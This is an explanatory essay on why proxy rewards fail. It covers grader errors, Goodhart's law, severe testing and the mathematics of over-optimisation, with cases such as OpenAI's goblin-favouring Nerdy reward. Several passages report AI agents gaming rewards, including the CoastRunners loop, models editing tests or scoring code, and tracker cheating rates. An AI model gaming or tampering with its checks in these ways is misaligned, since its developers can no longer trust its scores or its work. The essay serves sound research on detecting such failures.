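# Testing proxy objectives and reward functions by trying to falsify them

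## What proxy objectives are and how they fail

A proxy objective is a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure. Developers of AI systems rely on such scores because the true objective, what they want from the system, is usually too vague or too much work to check on every output. OpenAI gives "How helpful is this response?" and "How factually accurate is this claim?" as two examples from its own work. A person has to read carefully to answer either question, and a training run needs far more answers than people can supply, so developers use a score that is easier to compute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common proxies: user ratings in place of helpful conversation, benchmark scores in place of competence, and unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and check the result) in place of working code.

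The substitution matters most in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and produces an output or a series of actions. A reward function turns the result into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a program, another model or a list of criteria. Many papers use the term "verifier" instead.

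A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how completely the training depends on that one number. For each task the policy produces a group of $G$ responses, and the grader gives each a reward $r_i$, often simply 1 or 0. Let $m$ be the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, GRPO computes for each response an advantage

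$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

and makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Suppose the grader accepts two responses out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted responses is in fact wrong, it still gets its +1.73. (If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.) Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, draw the general moral that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, mistakes included.

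### Kinds of grader

Executable checks are the easiest graders to describe. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, runs the policy's code against a set of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. RLVR is cheap and needs no human annotators, and developers have widely assumed that it is hard to game. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which presents RLVR as all but eliminating gaming because a policy cannot trick a compiler. That may be right about compilers, but someone also has to write the tests, and a compiler does not check whether they are adequate.

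No program can score helpfulness or tone, so developers collect people's judgements of responses and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its predictions become the reward. OpenAI used this method to align models like GPT-3 with human intent, and concedes that even human preferences can fail to measure what the company really cares about. The reward therefore approximates people's preferences, which themselves approximate the true objective.

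A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where answer keys are scarce. The judge may misapply a criterion, or the criteria may be the wrong ones. These two failures are independent, and Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only the first.

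Benchmark scores are proxies too, although they are usually used to compare finished models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and the share of tasks solved is taken as a measure of general competence. Training and benchmarks often share graders. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, notes that the programs that reward maths models during RLVR also produce the accuracy figures on benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K, so one faulty checker can distort both the training and the benchmark results. NIST, the US standards institute, says an evaluation's tasks and scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the models under evaluation.

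### False positives and false negatives

A grader that only accepts or rejects outputs can fail by accepting a wrong output, called a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, called a false negative.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | Right verdict: 10,000 where the key has 10,000 | False negative: 12/36 where the key has 1/3 |
| **Incorrect output** | False positive: 10,001 where the key has 10,000 | Right verdict: 101 where the key has 100 |

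Both mistakes in the table come from the research literature. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the rejected fraction to illustrate how brittle rule-based checkers can be, and Xin found a checker that accepts the 10,001.

Papers usually report these errors as rates. The false positive rate is the share of *incorrect* outputs that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that it rejects. If a grader with both rates at 10% scores 100 responses to hard problems, 20 of them correct, it accepts 18 correct responses and 8 incorrect ones. Nearly a third of the responses it rewards are therefore wrong, even though both error rates are only 10%. At the same error rates, this fraction is larger for a policy that is weaker at the task.

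The type of error a grader makes most often depends on what it checks and who built it. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions in both groups.

Both definitions also depend on what the developer means by "correct." A response that reaches 1/3 through two errors that cancel out is correct if the developer wants right answers, but a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning. Inspecting the grader's code can't settle which it is, because that depends on the true objective.

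### Three ways a score can fail

The score may leave out something that matters. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking is hard, so the agent flipped the red block over instead, which put its bottom face on top. The height was measured correctly, but the designers had not required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or the block to line up with the blue one, presumably because no person would think either needed stating. Learned graders have similar gaps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

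A grader can also fail by wrongly implementing a rule that its designer got right. The checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 is an example. Its designer wanted to forgive rounding, and so allowed any answer within one part in ten thousand of the key. If the key is 5,000, the checker rejects 5,001, which is off by two parts in ten thousand. If the key is 10,000, an error of one is exactly at the limit. When Xin tested the checker with answers that were off by one, it accepted none for keys below 10,000 and all for keys of 10,000 or more. Other checkers in the same audit rejected correct answers, for example because a full stop followed the answer. The fault can also lie outside the comparison, in a wrong answer key or in the code that extracts the final answer from a page of working.

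Finally, the system may interfere with the scoring itself. Designers commonly assume that the agent cannot affect the rule that scores it. Krakovna and colleagues call violations of this assumption reward tampering. They observe that the assumption holds in a sealed simulation but fails in the real world, where every reward function sits on some computer. A coding agent with permission to edit files can easily violate it, since the tests are files. NIST quotes an early 2025 report in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, observed models raising their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code" and by getting hold of the answers that the evaluators used to check their work.

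These failures call for different repairs. An omission means changing what the score measures, a faulty implementation means fixing code or data, and interference means taking away access. Some cases fit more than one category. Krakovna and colleagues also report an agent that was learning to grasp an object from human feedback, and that learned to hover its gripper between the object and the camera so that the evaluator thought it had succeeded. This could count as an omission, because the score left out the difference between grasping and seeming to grasp, or as interference, because the agent tampered with the evaluator's view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides failures into flawed reward signals and loopholes in the learning environment, but calls the boundary necessarily fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task jointly.

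### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general worry about proxies is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates it with wedding rings: ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without them. Steele also suspects Goodhart of overstating the point for effect. A safer claim is that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. How much less reliable depends on the measure and on how strongly people optimize for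 it, and can partly be predicted mathematically.

In AI, the corresponding behaviour is called reward hacking or specification gaming, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective. The standard historical example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI was using in 2016 to measure reinforcement learning agents. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game had not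 malfunctioned, and the agent did not need to tamper with the scoring, because the score did not depend on finishing the race.

An exploit counts as a hack whether or not the agent "meant" to cheat. NIST likewise judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Some surprising routes to a high score are not hacks. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which astonished human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Both were unforeseen and both served the stated objective, but in Go the stated objective was also the true one. Developers should expect more surprises, both good and bad, as training algorithms improve.

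Current language models do this too, some far more often than others. The security startup Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Gray Swan says in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents meet such chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. Even at the best model's rate, an agent that met a thousand of them would cheat about eight times.

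However, these figures measure models, not the quality of any training reward. A model can behave well in Gray Swan's scenarios even if some of the rewards that trained it were easy to exploit, because its developer may have later trained the habit away. A grader can also have a flaw that no model has exploited yet. A developer therefore can't use a ranking of finished agents to tell whether a particular set of unit tests rewards working code.

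Every proxy comes with a description of what it measures, and that description is usually all the developer has. OpenAI's description for CoastRunners was that a high score means a well-run race. This was sensible and fitted human players, the vast majority of whom try to finish. May a developer accept a score based on such a description, or must the score first survive serious attempts to show that it rewards the wrong thing?

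## Why a description is weak evidence for a reward

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained models for this role with a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that, although nothing in that description suggests goblins, the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and the company's models picked up the habit.

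OpenAI's investigation began with user complaints rather than a check on the reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users found the model oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

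OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which outputs containing such mentions became examples for further training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit.

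Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models to adopt one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested them under the other 14. A habit tended to spread further when the training prompt kept the model close to its default persona. The correlation between distance from the default and confinement of the habit was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Since these models learned from examples and not from a reward, the experiment doesn't show why the reward gave higher scores to mentions of goblins.

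Before training on the reward, OpenAI could have compared outputs from the same task, using only a batch of outputs and their scores. However, answers with goblins in them may also be more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness should score those higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test that better isolates a single feature. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen that feature while keeping the others much the same, the reward model scores both versions, and three people judge which is better. For the Nerdy reward, this would have meant adding a goblin to an already playful answer and checking whether the score rose.

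Hardly anyone would have thought to check for goblins in advance, but a developer can run the same-task comparison for every common word, then rewrite answers only for the words that stand out.

### What counts as a test

Reading the high-scoring outputs would probably not have raised suspicion, because a Nerdy answer that mentions a goblin still looks Nerdy and so seems to confirm that the reward works.

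The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls a similar experience with the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919 Popper described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behavior. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, the theory says that both feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one through a crime and the other through a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it by showing the stars in their usual positions.

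Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory and should count only when they come from a risky prediction. A good theory rules something out, and a genuine test is an attempt to observe what it rules out. "This reward encourages a nerdy personality" rules out very little, since it is compatible with a reward for goblins, puns or long digressions about Star Trek. Even after the goblins were discovered, someone defending the reward could have argued that goblins are playful and so the reward was working. Popper allows that such a rescue is always possible, but it leaves the claim without much content. A developer can test a more specific claim, such as "Adding a goblin to an answer does not raise its score", and find out whether it is false.

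In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) says that Popper never worked out what makes one test more severe than another. Her requirement has two parts. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be very unlikely that the claim would have passed so well if it were false. The second part depends on what the test can detect, so a developer who sincerely looks for flaws with a method that could not find them has not tested the reward severely.

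Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) has a weaker version that almost anyone can accept, which is that a result is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim. One of Mayo's examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University that used a statistical model to choose chemotherapy for cancer patients. A student revealed that during validation the model's developers had thrown out more than half of the samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another centre kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

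A description fails even the weak requirement. OpenAI would have described the Nerdy reward in the same words whether or not it favoured goblins.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced much the same problem with tests of traits like anxiety, which have no agreed measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct and ask what justifies interpreting test scores as a measure of it. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if the test's maker claims that it measures anxiety, someone may reply that it measures academic ambition, and more data are needed to settle the question. If the test measures anxiety, scores should rise with other signs of anxiety, such as friends'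 ratings of tenseness, and should be unrelated to things like career aims. Measurement theorists now call these convergent and discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 AI benchmarks.

Cronbach and Meehl complain that many test makers offered an elaborate theory instead of evidence, and write that "rationalization is not construct validation". An explanation of a reward model may likewise be no more than a plausible story. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore keeps a proposed explanation of a reward model's bias only if editing the responses, in both directions, changes the scores as the explanation predicts.

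A test is a reasonable measure of intellectual functioning if coaching for it improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, and a poor one if only the scores improve. This check is particularly apt for a reward, because reinforcement learning coaches an agent to score well on the reward, with far more practice than any pupil gets.

A small irrelevant component in a measure matters more when the measure is used as a reward. Cronbach and Meehl want testers to state how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. An employer using the test might tolerate that. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's unstated preference could pass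 to the model it scored through a few per cent of the reward's variance. Removing that part of the reward in two of its experimental settings stopped the transfer, while the rest still taught the model the required format. A high correlation with the right answer is therefore not enough to show that a reward is safe to train on.

### How far a passed test should move a developer

Severity has a simple counterpart in probability. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a reward is flawed. Let $c$ be the probability that the test catches a flawed reward, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly fails a sound one. If the reward passes, Bayes' theorem gives

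$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 50 of 100 rewards are flawed, and a test never fails a sound one. If the test catches 20% of the flawed rewards, 40 of the 90 that pass are flawed, so a reward that passes still has a 44% chance of being flawed. If it catches 90%, 5 of the 55 that pass are flawed, so the chance is 9%.

| Evidence | Catches a flawed reward | Fails a sound reward | Chance of a flaw after passing |
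|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Weak test | 20% | 0% | 44% |
| Strong test | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| Harsh test | 90% | 85% | 40% |

The harsh test in the last row catches as many flaws as the strong one, but it fails nearly everything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same pair of rates to argue that an attack's value as evidence depends on how much the test's results differ between flawed and sound systems, not on the attack's success rate.

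Ten independent weak tests would do about as well as one strong test, leaving a 10% chance of a flaw. However, independent tests are hard to get. Running the same weak test ten times mostly misses the same flaws each time. For example, a reward that gives higher scores for mentioning goblins will pass any number of checks for length bias.

Mayo would object to taking these percentages too literally, because severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Physicists, for example, thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested for it well. The 50% starting figure is also only an illustration, and a developer with a poor record of writing rewards should start higher.

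A reward can also be flawed in different ways. In an example Mayo borrows, someone sees one white swan. This refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" if those are the only two options, but it hardly rules out that 30% are white. Similarly, a test can show that a reward does not favour long answers without showing that the reward is sound. Suppose half of the flawed rewards favour length and half favour odd words, and a test catches 90% of the first group but none of the second. The test then catches only 45% of flawed rewards, and a reward that passes still has about a 35% chance of being flawed. A catch rate therefore means little unless the developer also states which flaws it covers.

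### Could a proof do better?

Tests sample a reward's behaviour, while a proof, where one is available, covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody would have thought to test. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however persuasive the policy's output is. It can't check whether the formal statement means what the developer intended.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, offer a proof about a reward itself. Their agent learns to predict data, and they reward it for getting better. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ be the model's prediction error after step $t$, measured on a fixed "sealed audit": data that the agent can't choose, alter or look at, except through whatever scores the auditor releases. The reward at each step is the fall in that error:

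$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t).$$

These rewards sum to $\mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$, the error at the start minus the error at the end, because every intermediate term cancels. An agent therefore gains nothing by forgetting something in order to relearn it. If the error goes from 3.0 to 2.4, back up to 2.7 and down to 2.0, the rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7, which sum to 1.0.

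In practice the auditor has only a finite panel of examples. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between a model's error on the panel and its error on the full audit distribution, over all models the agent could reach. The total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long training lasts. The core of the argument has been checked in Lean.

Mittal and Gupta also ran experiments in which they broke the assumptions one at a time:

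| Assumption | Result without it |
|---|---|
| The agent pays for getting worse | With negative rewards set to zero, reward reached 1.42 although the model had got slightly worse |
| Scores come from a fixed audit | Scores on the agent's own data overstated progress about 40 times |
| The model can't memorise the panel | An apparent gain of 2.39 concealed a true loss of 1.50 |
| The auditor limits feedback from a reused panel | An attacker who saw only the scores beat the $2\Delta$ limit in all 20 runs |

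These conditions are demanding for a large neural network. If it can memorise the panel, $\Delta$ is so large that the guarantee is correct but useless. Mittal and Gupta also state that they do not certify that the audit captures everything a deployer cares about. A developer who adopts their reward no longer has to test whether the agent can farm it by forgetting and relearning, but someone still has to test whether the seal holds and whether prediction error on that audit tracks the true objective.

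### When the reference is wrong

Suppose a developer adds goblins to fifty Nerdy answers, the scores rise, and a panel of people prefers the originals. The reward may be at fault, but the panel may instead dislike the whole Nerdy style, or the rewriting may have made the answers more playful in general and the reward responded to that. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about psychological tests. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed.

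Sometimes a proxy should override the reference it was meant to match. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, rightly or not, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a child's IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid. People likewise first used thermometers as a stand-in for the sense of touch and later used them to correct it.

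The usual reply is that the rival explanations lead to different predictions, so a developer can test them separately. Using a panel of people who enjoy the Nerdy style would show whether taste was the problem. Replacing the goblins with equally playful badgers would show whether the reward gives higher scores to creatures or only to jokes. Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who revises an interpretation after a failure must test the new one on fresh data, so a developer can't blame the panel every time.

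For practical use, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test and treat a negative result as a "stop sign" until someone has reconciled the disagreement. Similarly, if a reward and its reference disagree, the developer has good reason not to train on the reward yet, even if the reference later turns out to be wrong. A pass is also open to doubt because the reference may be wrong in the same way as the reward. If both favor goblins, for example, they will agree.

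### Can any number of tests establish safety?

No finite set of tests can prove that a reward has no flaw. In Popper's terms, a theory that survives a serious attempt at refutation is corroborated, but it may still fail later. The tests still have value, and a developer who dismisses them because they fall short of proof has even less reason to rely on a description.

Kaur responds by asking which claims a given set of tests can support. A modest number of clean trials is informative about failures that occur about once in a hundred trials, but even a hundred thousand clean trials are weak evidence against failures that occur once in a hundred thousand. Kaur concludes that for rare failures, a more discriminating test is better than a longer one.

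Kaur's calculation is also hard to apply to rewards because it assumes roughly independent trials at a fixed failure rate, while training makes high-scoring outputs more common. A flaw that affects one output in a hundred thousand at the start may affect a great many by the end, as long as the policy finds it once and it earns a high reward. A flaw's rarity in a random sample is therefore little reassurance, and a good test has to search for outputs that score higher than they should.

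### When a description and inspection are enough

Some scores, like winning at Go, need no separate evidence of validity because they define what the developer wants. Cronbach and Meehl allow this when everyone accepts a procedure as an adequate definition of the thing measured. The developer then only has to confirm that the program applies the rules correctly and that the policy can't interfere with it.

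If the program is short and takes few possible inputs, reading it and trying them all may be enough to establish what it rewards. But inspection is also a test, and it catches only some faults. A person can read that a maths checker allows errors of one part in ten thousand and still not notice that it will accept 10,001 for 10,000. For a reward model, reading the code shows almost nothing about which answers it scores highly. Rogero describes the Nerdy reward as a reward model.

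Inspection may also be enough when little depends on the score. If a developer uses the score to choose between three drafts and a person then reads the winner, a bias toward drafts that mention goblins will do little harm. The developer needs much better evidence before using the same score in a long training run.

Finally, an incomplete score is sometimes harmless even under heavy optimization. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two goods, $x$ and $y$, limited by $x + y \leq 5$. Their true value is $x + 2y$, but the proxy counts only $y$. If neither quantity can be negative, maximizing the proxy gives $y = 5$ and $x = 0$, which also maximizes the true value, at 10. But to rely on this, the developer must know that a unit of $y$ is worth more than a unit of $x$, and people often use a proxy because they can't make that comparison.

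## What optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers a model writes contains an exploit, and that the exploit scores higher than any honest answer. A developer who reads 500 ordinary answers has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of never seeing it. If the developer instead draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$ sampling), that answer will contain the exploit whenever any answer in the batch does, which happens 63% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). Selection makes the exploit about 630 times as common among the kept answers without changing the model. This can happen without the model or the selection method having any information about how the grader works. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a policy on the grader's mistakes.

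The same exploit can make the true objective rise and then fall. Suppose the quality of honest answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures quality perfectly, except that it gives the exploit a score of 5 when its true quality is 0. Across ordinary answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.99.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is the exploit | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
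|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who stopped at 100 samples would see quality improve at every step. By 10,000 samples, quality has fallen back to where it started, even though the proxy score is at its highest.

Selection can also help the tester. A developer who reads only the highest-scoring answer from each of ten batches of 1,000 will almost certainly find the exploit. The developer would have to read all 10,000 answers to be equally sure of finding it without selection.

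The calculation assumes that the exploit outscores honest work. If the grader only accepts or rejects, an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer, and its share of the accepted answers depends on how hard the task is. The exploit makes up about 0.5% of accepted answers on a problem that the model solves honestly 20% of the time, but half on a problem that it solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts.

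### When every score contains some error

Most proxies are slightly wrong about everything, not badly wrong about one thing. Write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent normal variables with equal variance, a high score is as likely to come from luck as from quality, so half of the proxy's gain is real. With both standard deviations at 1, the best of 100 samples has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. In general the real share is

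$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

so an error with three times the standard deviation of the true value leaves only a tenth. But the true value never falls. At 10,000 samples the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7, and the developer has still gained, though less than the score suggests.

This result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, let the chance of an error above $t$ be $1/t^2$. Among 10,000 samples, the largest error is typically above 100, while the largest true value is about 4. The sample with the largest error therefore nearly always has the highest proxy score, and its true value is average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which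 over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which law applies.

The effect of optimisation also depends on how the proxy's error relates to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is small. The true value averages 1 overall but only 0.02 when the error is 100, so selecting for a high proxy score in this example selects for bad outputs.

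Even normally distributed scores can cause a decline if their spread depends on whether the answer is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives correct answers a higher average score ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but scores wrong answers more erratically ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). In small batches the higher average usually wins. In large ones the wider spread wins, and the chance of selecting a correct answer eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

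$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score 1 higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up at about 7 samples when their standard deviation is 1.5, and at about 3,000 when it is 1.25.

Developers often judge a reward model by how reliably it scores the better of two answers higher. According to Yano and colleagues, that accuracy determines whether choosing the higher-scoring of two samples beats taking a single sample, but not what happens when choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000.

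### KL divergence and Catastrophic Goodhart

Reinforcement learning has no $n$, so researchers usually measure how far it has moved a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy $Q$ and an optimised policy $P$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as $P$ concentrates on outputs that $Q$ rarely produces. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

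Training on human preferences commonly subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$, from the reward, where $P$ is the policy being trained and $Q$ is a reference policy. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. However, a policy can exploit the reward model often even when the KL divergence is small. Raising the frequency of an exploit from 0.1% to 10% of outputs adds only 0.37 nats, less than taking the best of four samples does.

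*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the starting policy gets a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time has an average reward about 20 higher, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting policy. Another policy could produce rewards above a million, but only once in 100,000 outputs. Its average reward is also about 20 higher, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. In the same way, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the high rewards come from errors and the true value has a light tail, the average true value stays about the same, because the policy almost always behaves as before. "Catastrophic"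 here means only that the optimisation achieved nothing.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the true value as large as desired. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring sequences found only bizarre ones. Using the best of these 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

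That is decent evidence that these two models would not have failed in this particular way, but it doesn't show whether other rewards would. Kwa and colleagues think independence is probably false in practice. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high reward exist, not that training finds them. A reward limited to 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, so this result doesn't apply to a simple pass-or-fail grader, though such a grader can still have exploits.

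### Where the true reward peaks

To measure over-optimisation, a researcher needs the true objective, which is the very thing that is usually too expensive to measure. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised GPT-3-series policies against the smaller models. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true reward above its starting level followed

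$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage.

Setting the derivative of the true reward to zero gives its peak. For best-of-$n$ the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples, so a test that stopped at 100 would show only improvement.

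Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at small distances, where its slope approaches infinity. Optimisation did less damage when the reward model was larger. A KL penalty did not raise the true reward available at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

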